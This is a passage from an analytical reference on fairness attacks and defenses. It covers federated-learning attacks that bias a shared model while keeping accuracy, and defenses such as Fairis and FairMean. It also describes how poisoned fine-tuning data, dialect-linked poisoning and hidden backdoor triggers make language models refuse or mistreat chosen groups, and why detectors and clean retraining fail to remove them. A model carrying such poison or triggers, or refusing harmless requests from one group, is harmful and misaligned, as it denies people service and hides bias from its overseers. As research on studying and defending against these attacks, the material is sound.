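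For linear regression on census data, Meyer and colleagues found large racial gaps in certification rates in Wisconsin and Oregon, where few residents are Black, but minimal gaps in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland. In Wisconsin, about 680 of the 26,153 training records (2.6%) are for Black people. A 1% error budget allows 262 labels to change, which is more than a third of the number of Black people's labels. When only Black people's labels could be wrong, certification rates in Wisconsin rose greatly for White people but hardly at all for Black people.

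These certificates show that a prediction is stable, not that it is fair. A model that refuses every woman regardless of the labels would receive a certificate for every refusal. But the certificates limit how much the parity gap among the tested people can change. If the method certifies 90% of men's predictions and 80% of women's, wrong labels can change the gap by at most 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. For the tree on COMPAS at 0.4%, the limit is useless because no Black person's prediction has a certificate.

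A more serious limitation here is that the linear regression method does not directly apply to models trained with reweighting or a fairness constraint. Chang and colleagues found these models more fragile under poisoning. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a person could review uncertified cases, but on data like Wisconsin's this would send a larger share of Black applicants to manual review.

### A test across visual domains

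Benchmarks test models under particular shifts, and their results don't guarantee anything about other shifts. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 100,000 images of faces in four visual domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labeled each image, with 42 annotations covering 15 attributes. Both the look of the images and the correlations between sensitive attributes and other labels vary across domains.

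For the main fairness test, Lin and colleagues took six methods designed for such shifts, trained each on three domains, and had it predict whether people in the fourth were elderly. They averaged the results over the four choices of held-out domain. With gender as the sensitive attribute, accuracy was between 74.6% and 82.3%, and the parity gap was between about 0.13 and 0.15. With race (Black or not), accuracy was between 69.1% and 74.5%, and every method had a parity gap of at least 0.16. Equalized odds gaps were similar. With gender as the sensitive attribute, FEDORA, the most accurate method on two older face datasets, reached 90% to 92% accuracy on those but only 82.2% on the new one. Its parity gap was also larger on the new dataset (0.125, compared with 0.090 and 0.105).

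Accuracy is a poor guide on this task. In a separate test without fairness methods, one model was 88.2% accurate at predicting age but had an F1 score of about 0.04 because it found almost none of the elderly faces. If both tests define age in the same way, labeling every face as not elderly would be more accurate than all six fairness methods and would produce no gap. Averaging over domains can also hide a severe failure in one of them. Going from photographs to cartoons is a much larger visual change than most face classifiers will have to handle, so the benchmark is better for comparing methods than for predicting the gap at a new site.

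### When the perturbation is outside the assumptions

Each guarantee allows some things to change and holds others fixed.

| Method | What may change | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein audit | Features, within the radius | Group shares, and base rates within groups |
| Shifty | The mix of one demographic attribute | Features and labels within each category |
| Linear regression certificate | A set number of training labels | Training features and the person's own features |
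| Decision tree certificate | A set number of missing, fake or mislabeled records | The person's own features |

A certificate can remain valid while the fairness gap grows. In the hospital's prior shift, the disease became more common among women and demographic parity failed. If no patient's blood level had been within δ of the cut-off, a Wasserstein audit that let each patient's blood level change by at most δ would have reported a worst-case gap of zero. Every prediction might also have had a certificate against wrong training labels. Both results would have been correct, but neither covered a change in which patients arrive, because the audit held base rates fixed and the certificates concerned only how the model treats a given patient.

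The hospital could notice this shift without waiting for diagnoses, because the model would flag a larger share of women. The concept shift caused by the new drug would be harder to detect, because the flags would stay the same. The hospital could find the new gap in false positive rates only after learning which flagged women were healthy.

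## Can fairness be protected when many parties train one model?

In federated learning, several clients, such as banks or hospitals, train one model without pooling their records. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on private data and sends back an update, which is the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts the next round. Because the server has no access to the records, it cannot check the labels or how a client trained. A malicious client can therefore corrupt the model by tampering with its update directly, as well as by poisoning its data.

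### Two meanings of fairness

Researchers in this area use "fairness" for two goals. Group fairness concerns demographic groups, as in the rest of this reference. Client parity means that the model works about equally well for every client. Suppose two banks each have the figures in the first section's table. The shared model classifies 80% of applicants correctly at both banks, so client parity is perfect, yet each bank approves 60% of men and 36% of women.

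Evening out performance across clients does not protect group fairness. *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) tested an attack on CelebA in which each participating client had a 10% chance of being malicious. With ordinary averaging, the equal opportunity gap between men and women rose from 0.23 to 0.41, while accuracy fell only from 91% to 88%. With q-FFL, which evens out performance by giving more weight to clients with high loss, the gap rose from 0.19 to 0.36. With two methods designed for group fairness, the gap started at 0.15 and 0.16 and rose to 0.31 in both cases.

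### How one client can bias the model unnoticed

A model can become much less fair without becoming less accurate. Suppose an attacker changes the bank's model so that it approves the 12 creditworthy men it used to refuse and refuses 12 creditworthy women it used to approve. It is still right about 160 of the 200 applicants, so a server that checks only accuracy would not detect the change. But the parity gap doubles from 0.24 to 0.48, and the equal opportunity gap rises from 0.05 to 0.55.

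Fairness methods often reduce accuracy, and Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PFATTACK* that an attacker may simply want to regain it rather than harm anyone. They split US census data by state into 51 clients and made one the attacker. The parity gap between white and non-white people rose under all four combinations of fairness methods they tested, and accuracy improved.

Many defenses discard or limit updates that look unusual. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbors, the median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the extremes before averaging. These rules compare parameters and do not check whether the model's decisions differ between men and women. None of the three stopped the attack by Gao and colleagues, who observed that restoring the bias changed the parameters only slightly. *ProDiGy* (2025) notes that malicious updates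 are also harder to recognize when clients have different kinds of data, because honest updates then vary too.

The same rules can work against honest clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested them on medical data from four to six hospitals or regions. Even without an attacker, the median and similar rules gave the least influence to clients with unusual updates. In the heart disease data, the client with the least influence was the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, but in the skin image data it was the largest center, with more than half of the images. One attack on the heart data, which kept its updates within the normal spread, lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median rule but by only 0.3 points under plain averaging.

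### One attacker among ten clients

Kasyap, Fang and colleagues reported in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (October 2025) that a single malicious client could increase bias by up to 90%. Their attacker trains for both accuracy and a larger fairness gap. They tested the attack on five datasets, usually with ten clients and records divided at random, and averaged ten runs. The table shows the results on Adult for all seven aggregation rules they tested. Multi-Krum averages several updates instead of keeping one. FairFed gives less weight to clients whose own gap is far from the overall gap, and FairTrade has clients train for both fairness and accuracy.

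| Rule | Parity gap: no attacker | Parity gap: one attacker | Parity gap: two attackers | Accuracy: no attacker | Accuracy: one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 | 70.8% | 72.4% |
| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 | 67.0% | 72.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.353 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 69.6% | 71.7% |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.432 | 71.7% | 71.9% |
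| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 | 70.8% | 70.0% |

The 90% figure comes from FairTrade on another dataset, KDD, where one attacker raised the parity gap from 0.001 to 0.010. This is an increase of less than one percentage point, but Kasyap and colleagues divide it by the gap after the attack, which gives 90%. The 7-point increase under ordinary averaging on Adult, which they report as 16%, matters more in practice.

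FairFed gave almost no protection on Adult. When clients have similar data, their gaps are also similar, so FairFed treats them almost the same. The median rule limited the increase to 2 points, but the gap was already large. FairTrade kept the gap smallest by far. Accuracy fell little under any rule, although none of these models matched the 75% accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone.

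The attack was stronger but easier to notice when Kasyap and colleagues divided the records by an attribute, so that clients held data on different kinds of people. With ordinary averaging, one attacker raised the gap from 0.314 to 0.591 and lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 59.6%. With two attackers, the gap reached 0.986 and accuracy fell to about 50%.

They also ran Meerza and Liu's attack on Adult with one attacker and randomly divided records. Under ordinary averaging, the attack left the parity gap unchanged at 0.371. Meerza and Liu reported a rise from 0.27 to 0.44 on the same dataset, but with a 20% chance that each client was malicious.

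### Fairis: less influence for less fair clients

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, proposed a defense in August 2026 that looks at fairness directly. Each client measures its model's equal opportunity gap on its own data and sends this number, F, to the server with its update. The server gives client k the weight

(η − Fₖ) / Σ(η − Fⱼ),

where the sum covers all clients and η is a constant slightly above 1. With η = 1.01 and three clients whose gaps are 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, the weights are 0.09, 0.44 and 0.47. Equal weighting would give each client 0.33.

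An attacker with a low weight could compensate by sending a huge update, so the server shrinks any update longer than a limit C. An attacker with weight w can move the model by at most w × C in each round, and this maximum falls as the attacker's reported gap rises. Trivedi and colleagues also proved that every client keeps some weight, and that a group of colluding clients loses influence if any member becomes less fair. These guarantees limit the attacker's influence but not the fairness gap that honest clients end up with, and small changes can add up over many rounds.

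The guarantees assume that every client, including the attacker, reports its gap honestly. An attacker that reports 0 gets the highest weight, and the server cannot check the number because it never sees the data. Verifying the sender's identity doesn't help, because a verified client can still report a false gap.

Even if every client reports its fairness score honestly, the scores can mislead, because a model can be fair at each client and unfair overall. Suppose the applicants who would repay a loan are 99 men and one woman at bank A, and one man and 99 women at bank B. A shared model approves all of these applicants at bank A and none at bank B. Each bank reports no gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and women, but across both banks the model approves 99% of creditworthy men and 1% of creditworthy women.

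Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis with three clients, one of them malicious, and averaged the results of three runs. The clients shared only two of their models' four layers. The table shows the attacker's weight for three strengths of attack, and how much the attacker's accuracy differed from that of an honest client in the same position.

| Dataset | Weight: 0.5 | Weight: 1 | Weight: 2 | Accuracy difference: 0.5 | Accuracy difference: 1 | Accuracy difference: 2 |
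|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.198 | 0.152 | 0.048 | 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 11.1 points |
| German Credit | 0.224 | 0.118 | 0.005 | 6.3 points | 7.0 points | 14.5 points |
| Adult | 0.335 | 0.336 | 0.183 | 18.3 points | 23.8 points | 20.1 points |

Fairis worked best on the Taiwan data, where it cut the attacker's weight by 41% to 54% even though the attacker's accuracy looked normal. On Adult, the attacker received slightly more than an equal share of the weight in the two weaker attacks. Fairis gives a client less than an equal share only if its fairness gap is above the average, and the honest clients' own models were so unfair that the attacker looked fair by comparison.

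Reducing the attacker's weight did not always help the honest clients. Under the strongest attack, their average gap on the Taiwan data was 0.409 with Fairis and 0.485 with ordinary averaging. On Adult, the figures were 0.510 and 0.519, a negligible difference given three runs. On German Credit, the gap with Fairis fell from 0.390 to 0.364 according to the paper's text, but rose slightly from 0.378 to 0.386 according to its table.

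Fairis can also widen the gap when no client is attacking. With ten honest clients on the Taiwan data, the average gap was 0.467, compared with 0.426 for ordinary averaging. This may be partly because Fairis doesn't account for how much data each client has. A variant that also weights clients by the size of their data reached 0.449.

### FairMean: a limit on extra weight

Methods for client parity face the same problem with clients that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found with small groups: a high loss can be a sign of neglect or of poisoning. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, proposed a compromise in September 2026. Each client multiplies its update by

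1 + κ × loss/(loss + τ).

The multiplier rises with the loss but never exceeds 1 + κ. The constant τ is the loss at which a client gets half of the maximum extra weight.

Suppose the model has a loss of 0.5 at a large hospital, 2 at a small clinic that it serves badly, and 8 at a third hospital with poisoned labels. If the updates are otherwise the same size and κ = τ = 1, the clients' shares of influence are:

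| Client | Loss | Equal weights | Weights proportional to loss | FairMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 27% |
| Neglected clinic | 2 | 33% | 19% | 34% |
| Poisoned hospital | 8 | 33% | 76% | 39% |

At one of its settings, q-FFL weights clients in proportion to their loss. This gives the poisoned hospital most of the influence and leaves the clinic worse off than equal weights would. FairMean avoids this, but it hardly helps the clinic and still gives the poisoned hospital more than a third of the influence. If the third hospital were honest and had a loss of 0.5, the clinic would get 38% of the influence with FairMean and 67% with proportional weights. The limit therefore reduces the help for neglected clients as well as the harm from poisoned ones.

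Discarding the client with the highest loss would remove the poison in this example, but with three honest clients it would remove the clinic. In *FedTilt* (2025), one parameter creates a similar conflict because it suppresses outliers when negative and magnifies them when positive.

Zheng and colleagues average all the updates because of an earlier proof. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when clients' data differ enough, plain averaging has an error of the best possible order under label poisoning, and methods that filter updates do not always do better.

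FairMean has two theoretical guarantees of its own. Without poisoning, the best model under its objective has losses at least as even across clients as the model with the lowest average loss, by a measure closely related to variance. With poisoning, the theorem concerns the gradient of the honest clients' objective, which is zero once training has nothing left to improve locally. Averaged over T rounds, the squared length of this gradient is at most

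2Φ₀/(sT) + δ²[(1 + κ)A + 2κG]².

Here Φ₀ is the objective's starting value, s is the step size and δ is the fraction of poisoned clients. A is an upper bound on how far a poisoned client's gradient can be from the honest average, and G is an upper bound on the size of honest gradients. More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. Halving δ divides the second term by four. A larger κ increases that term, so extra help for high-loss clients weakens the guarantee. The theorem does not bound how uneven the honest clients' results may be under attack.

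The experiments used ten clients and two image datasets. In the CIFAR-10 results below, two clients swapped their labels between fixed pairs of classes. Variance is measured across the honest clients' accuracies, in squared percentage points.

| Method | No attack: average accuracy | No attack: worst client | No attack: variance | Attack: average accuracy | Attack: worst client | Attack: variance |
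|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 71.5% | 54.6% | 40.9 | 60.0% | 33.0% | 203.4 |
| q-FFL | 67.9% | 57.2% | 40.5 | 62.7% | 38.4% | 131.2 |
| q-FFL with trimmed mean | 67.9% | 57.2% | 40.5 | 34.3% | 8.7% | 379.9 |
| AdaFed | 70.9% | 56.2% | 31.8 | 61.7% | 50.5% | 106.3 |
| FairMean | 70.2% | 55.9% | 34.5 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 99.3 |

q-FFL with a trimmed mean performed very badly under attack, which supports the decision not to filter. FairMean had the lowest variance and the best worst-client accuracy in all four combinations of dataset and attack. Its lead over AdaFed, another client-parity method, was small, and the tables do not show how much results varied between runs. On Fashion-MNIST without an attack, FairMean's variance was 18.4, higher than q-FFL's 16.1 and AdaFed's 12.5.

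### Attacks that nobody has tried on these defenses

Both defenses rely on malicious clients to follow part of the protocol. Trivedi and colleagues did not test forged fairness scores. In FairMean, each client applies the multiplier itself, and Zheng and colleagues consider only attackers who change labels. Neither their theorem nor their experiments cover a client that ignores the limit and sends a much larger update.

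No experiment has tested Fairis or FairMean against the original attacks of Meerza and Liu, Gao and colleagues, or Kasyap and colleagues, though the attacker in the Fairis experiments has a similar objective to Kasyap and colleagues' attacker. Both defenses are also untested against clients that coordinate to evade them, since the Fairis result on collusion is only a proof. FairMean's experiments did not measure any gap between demographic groups, so they cannot show whether it would stop an attacker who wants to disadvantage women at every client.

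Trivedi and colleagues did not compare Fairis with FairTrade either, and they call this the most important experiment missing from their work.

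## Do these problems and remedies carry over to language models?

To compare how a language model treats different groups, researchers first have to turn its answers into something they can count. They often send the same request twice and change only the group. For example, the applicant is a man in one version and a woman in the other, or the question is in Standard American English in one and African American English in the other. They then compare how often the model recommends approval, answers correctly, refuses, or writes something toxic. Because both versions describe the same case, a difference in the answers can't be explained by different repayment rates, as it could in the bank's records.

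Suppose a bank asks a model about 100 loan applications, each written once with a man as the applicant and once with a woman. The model approves 15 of them only when the applicant is a man and 5 only when the applicant is a woman. The flip rate, which is the share of decisions that change, is 20%, but the demographic parity gap is only 10 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the split were 10 and 10, the gap would be zero and the flip rate would still be 20%.

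Free text is harder to compare. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses three other language models to grade whether an answer's advice, assumed abilities and tone would be the same for the other group, and whether it comments needlessly on the person's group. The paper also labels each of about 2,500 prompt pairs by whether the group should matter, since some medical advice properly depends on sex. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for facts on behalf of users with different backgrounds and measured how similar the answers were. The models scored from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 means the same content. A model that gives different facts each time it is asked would also score low, even if the user's background had no effect.

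### Teaching a model to refuse one group

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, August 2025) showed that an attacker can use the same mechanism to make a model refuse harmless requests that involve a chosen group. The attacker adds examples of such refusals to the fine-tuning data, or publishes a poisoned adapter, a small file that other developers attach to a model to change its behavior.

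In the main experiment, 1,200 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned refusals. The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. The models were Llama-7B, Llama-13B, Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B. On average, the models refused 88% to 91% of requests about the targets and about 2% of requests on other topics. The demographic parity gap, here the difference in the share of requests answered, was 85 to 89 percentage points. Scores for general helpfulness and safety stayed about the same.

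Smaller amounts of poison also worked. With 2% of the data poisoned, Llama2-7B refused 68% of targeted requests, for a gap of 66 points. A narrower target, such as only questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, needs even less poison. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, or 20 examples, the gap was 71 points on Llama2-7B and 73 on Llama3.1-8B. Al Mamun and colleagues write that 0.1% is enough to induce bias, but they don't state a gap for any amount below 0.2%.

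The bias also spread to applications. A medical chatbot was built on a model with 1% of its training data poisoned, then trained on 10,000 ordinary doctor-patient exchanges. It still refused 23% of questions from South Asian patients and hardly any from others. In a hiring system with the same share of poisoned data, the model rejected 27% of qualified applicants' résumés that listed Stanford but only 2% of the same résumés with another university's name.

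Their explanation for why so little poison is enough uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Making a model refuse with probability α, when it now refuses with probability p, requires a change of at least

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 90% requires a change of 3.8, while raising the rate of some unusual answer from 0.01% to 90% requires at least 8.0. Models can already refuse, so the attacker only has to change when they do it.

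### Poison tied to a dialect

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American English with toxic, stereotyped answers and mixed these pairs into fine-tuning data. They then gave the models prompts in that dialect and their Standard American English translations, and scored the answers with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. The table shows the scores for the Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

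| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B: African American English | 1B: Standard | 3B: African American English | 3B: Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | About 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | About 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | About 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
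| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Answers to African American English were more toxic in all 14 comparisons, including the two without poison. At the highest doses the difference was usually large. The results otherwise follow no clear pattern. The 3B model scored lower with 4 or 40 poisoned examples than with none, and adding 200 examples to the larger dataset made the 1B model very toxic but hardly affected the 3B model. Abbas and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, and their results do not support their conclusion that larger models are more susceptible.

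Toxicity scores can also miss stereotypes in polite language, so GPT-4o was used to check for ten common ones. It found them in 34% of a small Qwen model's answers at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and in 42% at 5%, so the share depended little on the amount of poison. The poisoned models also responded to prompts that the clean models had refused with racial slurs that were not in the poisoned data, which suggests that the poison had weakened their safety training too.

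The percentage of poisoned data may be the wrong measure of the threat to large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters equally well, although the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Those attacks planted hidden triggers rather than targeting fairness. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that an attacker may find it easier to saturate the available text in a less widely used language. A small group in a classifier's training data is vulnerable for the same reason.

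### Triggers that harm only one group

An attacker can plant a hidden trigger, such as a word, phrase or image pattern, that causes a model to make errors only when the input concerns a target group. For example, a comment filter might let through toxic comments about Jewish people that contain the trigger, but otherwise work normally.

A fairness test on ordinary inputs misses this because those inputs almost never contain the trigger. Suppose the accuracy gap is 1 point without the trigger and 30 points with it. If one test input in 1,000 contained the trigger, the measured gap would be about 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 30 = 1.03 points. A larger test set would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30 points.

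*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) demonstrated such an attack on text classifiers, including one built on Llama-3-8B. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, August 2026) extended the idea to models that take both images and text. Its trigger was also designed to survive later training, since developers often download a model and keep updating it. In a test on skin images, the trigger made the model wrongly diagnose women with melanoma. The table shows accuracy gaps between the target group and everyone else, in percentage points.

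| Study and task | Gap without trigger | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, toxic comments | 2.1–3.2 | 42.8–46.3 |
| Xue and colleagues, tweets | 2.4–4.0 | 49.1–55.9 |
| Xue and colleagues, news topics | 0.9–1.2 | 76.5–79.3 |
| Luo and Shu, skin images, at release | 8.4 | 49.2 |
| Luo and Shu, skin images, after two updates | 0.6–1.5 | 27.6–33.0 |
| Luo and Shu, chest X-rays, after two updates | 1.4–5.2 | 13.7–15.3 |

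The skin image results are for LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters. At release, its gap without the trigger was 8.4 points, so a developer who tested it before the first update would have seen a warning sign. After two updates on clean data, overall accuracy was about 95% and the gap without the trigger had almost disappeared, but much of the gap with the trigger remained. Both studies covered only classification, so they do not show whether a trigger could make a model write worse advice for one group.

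### How much does wording alone matter?

When swapping the group named in a prompt changes a language model's answer, the cause may be the change in wording rather than the group. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of answers and paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

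They then repeated an earlier study of medical decisions and compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed about as many words. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and all five involved more expressive language rather than gender. But with only 100 patient descriptions, the study could easily have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would make real bias harder to detect. Similar flip rates don't rule out bias either, because gender swaps could push most decisions one way while paraphrases push them in both directions.

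Yang and colleagues found that changing biographies of professors and nurses from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would answer "professor", by about 0.5 across 4,472 biographies. For a biography with even odds, that would lower the probability from 50% to 38%. Most biographies were so clear-cut, however, that the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, so counting only changed answers would have shown almost no bias.

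Bias scores depend on the wording of the test. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared three equivalent wordings of a question with three identical repetitions. Rewording changed at least one answer in 10.5% of cases, and repetition did so in 6.3%. Across five wordings, bias scores moved by 5 to 14 points, though the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. When *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reversed the rating scale in a test of geographic bias, GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate on questions about intelligence rose from 10% to 61%. Some tests also accidentally change more than the demographic group. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in a collection of 9,450 prompts, 91% of the sets meant to differ only by race also differed in other wording.

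Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues (September 2026) concluded in *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination* that rewording prompts can reduce bias in some models. They had GPT-4 reword 40 questions from each of three tasks (logical deduction, sports and the colors of objects), then tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all released by 2024. Rewording raised Claude 3's score on logical deduction from 40.0% to 82.3% but lowered GPT-4's score on colored objects from 70.0% to 56.2%.

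Yousefi and colleagues use "bias" to mean a set of error rates, such as the share of positive answers that are wrong. Their questions do not compare demographic groups, and they report only one set of these rates per model and task, with no comparison before and after rewording. The study shows that wording affects accuracy, but it is not evidence about group fairness.

### Which remedies transfer?

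**Data curation.** Discarding the examples with the highest loss did not stop the refusal attack. When Al Mamun and colleagues discarded half of the data this way, they removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as much as random deletion would. Refusals are easy to learn, so the poisoned examples do not have unusually high loss. Roh and colleagues' sample selection also favors low-loss examples, so it would probably have the same problem.

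Checking every refusal by hand is so far only a suggestion. It seems feasible for a dataset like the researchers' own, with 300 genuine safety examples, but they consider it impractical at scale. A developer who downloads a finished adapter also has no training data to check. For models that summarize text, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) proposes flagging summaries that portray groups too differently. It sets the threshold using clean validation data, so, like FR-Train, it depends on a trusted sample.

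In a test by Xue and colleagues, two standard detectors classified about 54% and 58% of models correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The same detectors were right at least 94% of the time on ordinary triggers. A version that searched for a separate trigger in each group reached 70%, but on only 20 models, and the defender must guess which attribute the attacker chose. A detector of poisoned adapters classified all ten of Al Mamun and colleagues' adapters as harmless.

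The attack also worked in federated learning. When two of the ten clients were malicious, the shared model refused 91% to 97% of requests about the Democratic Party under four defenses, including Multi-Krum. The malicious updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones were, which made them hard to detect with rules that look for unusual updates.

**Clean fine-tuning.** Further training on clean data weakened the attacks but did not remove them. Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned Llama2-7B on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. After 150 passes, it still refused 19% to 27% of requests about the four targets, compared with an average of about 90% in the main experiment. The gaps were 19 to 26 points.

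Clean updates worked better against triggers that were not designed to survive them. In Luo and Shu's skin image test, they reduced the gaps from two older attacks from 56 and 64 points to between 6 and 10. Mixing old examples into the new training, a common way to stop models from forgetting, made the new attack stronger, with a gap of 71 points, because the model also retained the trigger. The size of this effect is unclear, since the paper reports gaps of 58 to 69 points without the old examples in this comparison but 28 to 33 in its main results. In another test, removing 30% of the model's neurons reduced the gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points.

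Hashimoto and colleagues applied worst-group training, which gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss, to an autocomplete language model in 2018, and it helped users of African-American English. Poisoned data can make this method less reliable. If the training data pair one group's requests with refusals, a model that learns to refuse has a low loss on that group, so the group would get no extra weight. Toxic answers that are hard to learn could instead attract extra weight, as poisoned images did in the experiments of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues.

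**Consistency across prompts.** *Position* (2026) proposes training models to answer similarly when a prompt is paraphrased or the user's group changes, as long as the group is irrelevant. In October 2026, Demir and colleagues tested the idea for group changes on Qwen3-4B, a small model, using prompts that differed in gender or race.

They first found that ordinary reinforcement learning makes bias worse. This training rewards answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person, so training improved the answers overall but widened the differences between groups.

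Their best method compares the two sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x and x′ be the two versions of a prompt, y and y′ the model's answers to them, r the reward, and τ a rule that swaps the group words in an answer. The method adds a correction to the rewards that pushes the model to reduce

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Suppose a reward model scores two sets of answers under the woman's prompt. The answers written for women average 6, and the answers written for men, with "he" changed to "she", average 7. The men's answers are better even for women, so training tries to close the 1-point gap. Both sets are scored under the same prompt because the reward model may score everything higher under one prompt than under another, which would make a comparison across prompts unreliable.

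This method received the best grades for open-ended answers. A simpler method, which made the model's word choices similar under both prompts, did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers, so good results on such tests don't show that a method also works for open-ended answers. All four methods that Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias, but none kept it as low as it was before reinforcement learning. One of their measures was DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people. On two Llama models, Yang and colleagues could not distinguish DiscrimEval's differences between groups from the effect of paraphrasing, so part of the growth in bias that Demir and colleagues measured may be greater sensitivity to wording in general.

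*Prompt Fairness* (2025) rewrites each prompt to remove style and demographic cues before the model answers. In principle, this could also prevent poisoned training data tied to a dialect from having an effect, because the dialect would never reach the model. But the rewriting would also remove information that a doctor might need, such as a patient's ethnicity when normal test results differ between groups.
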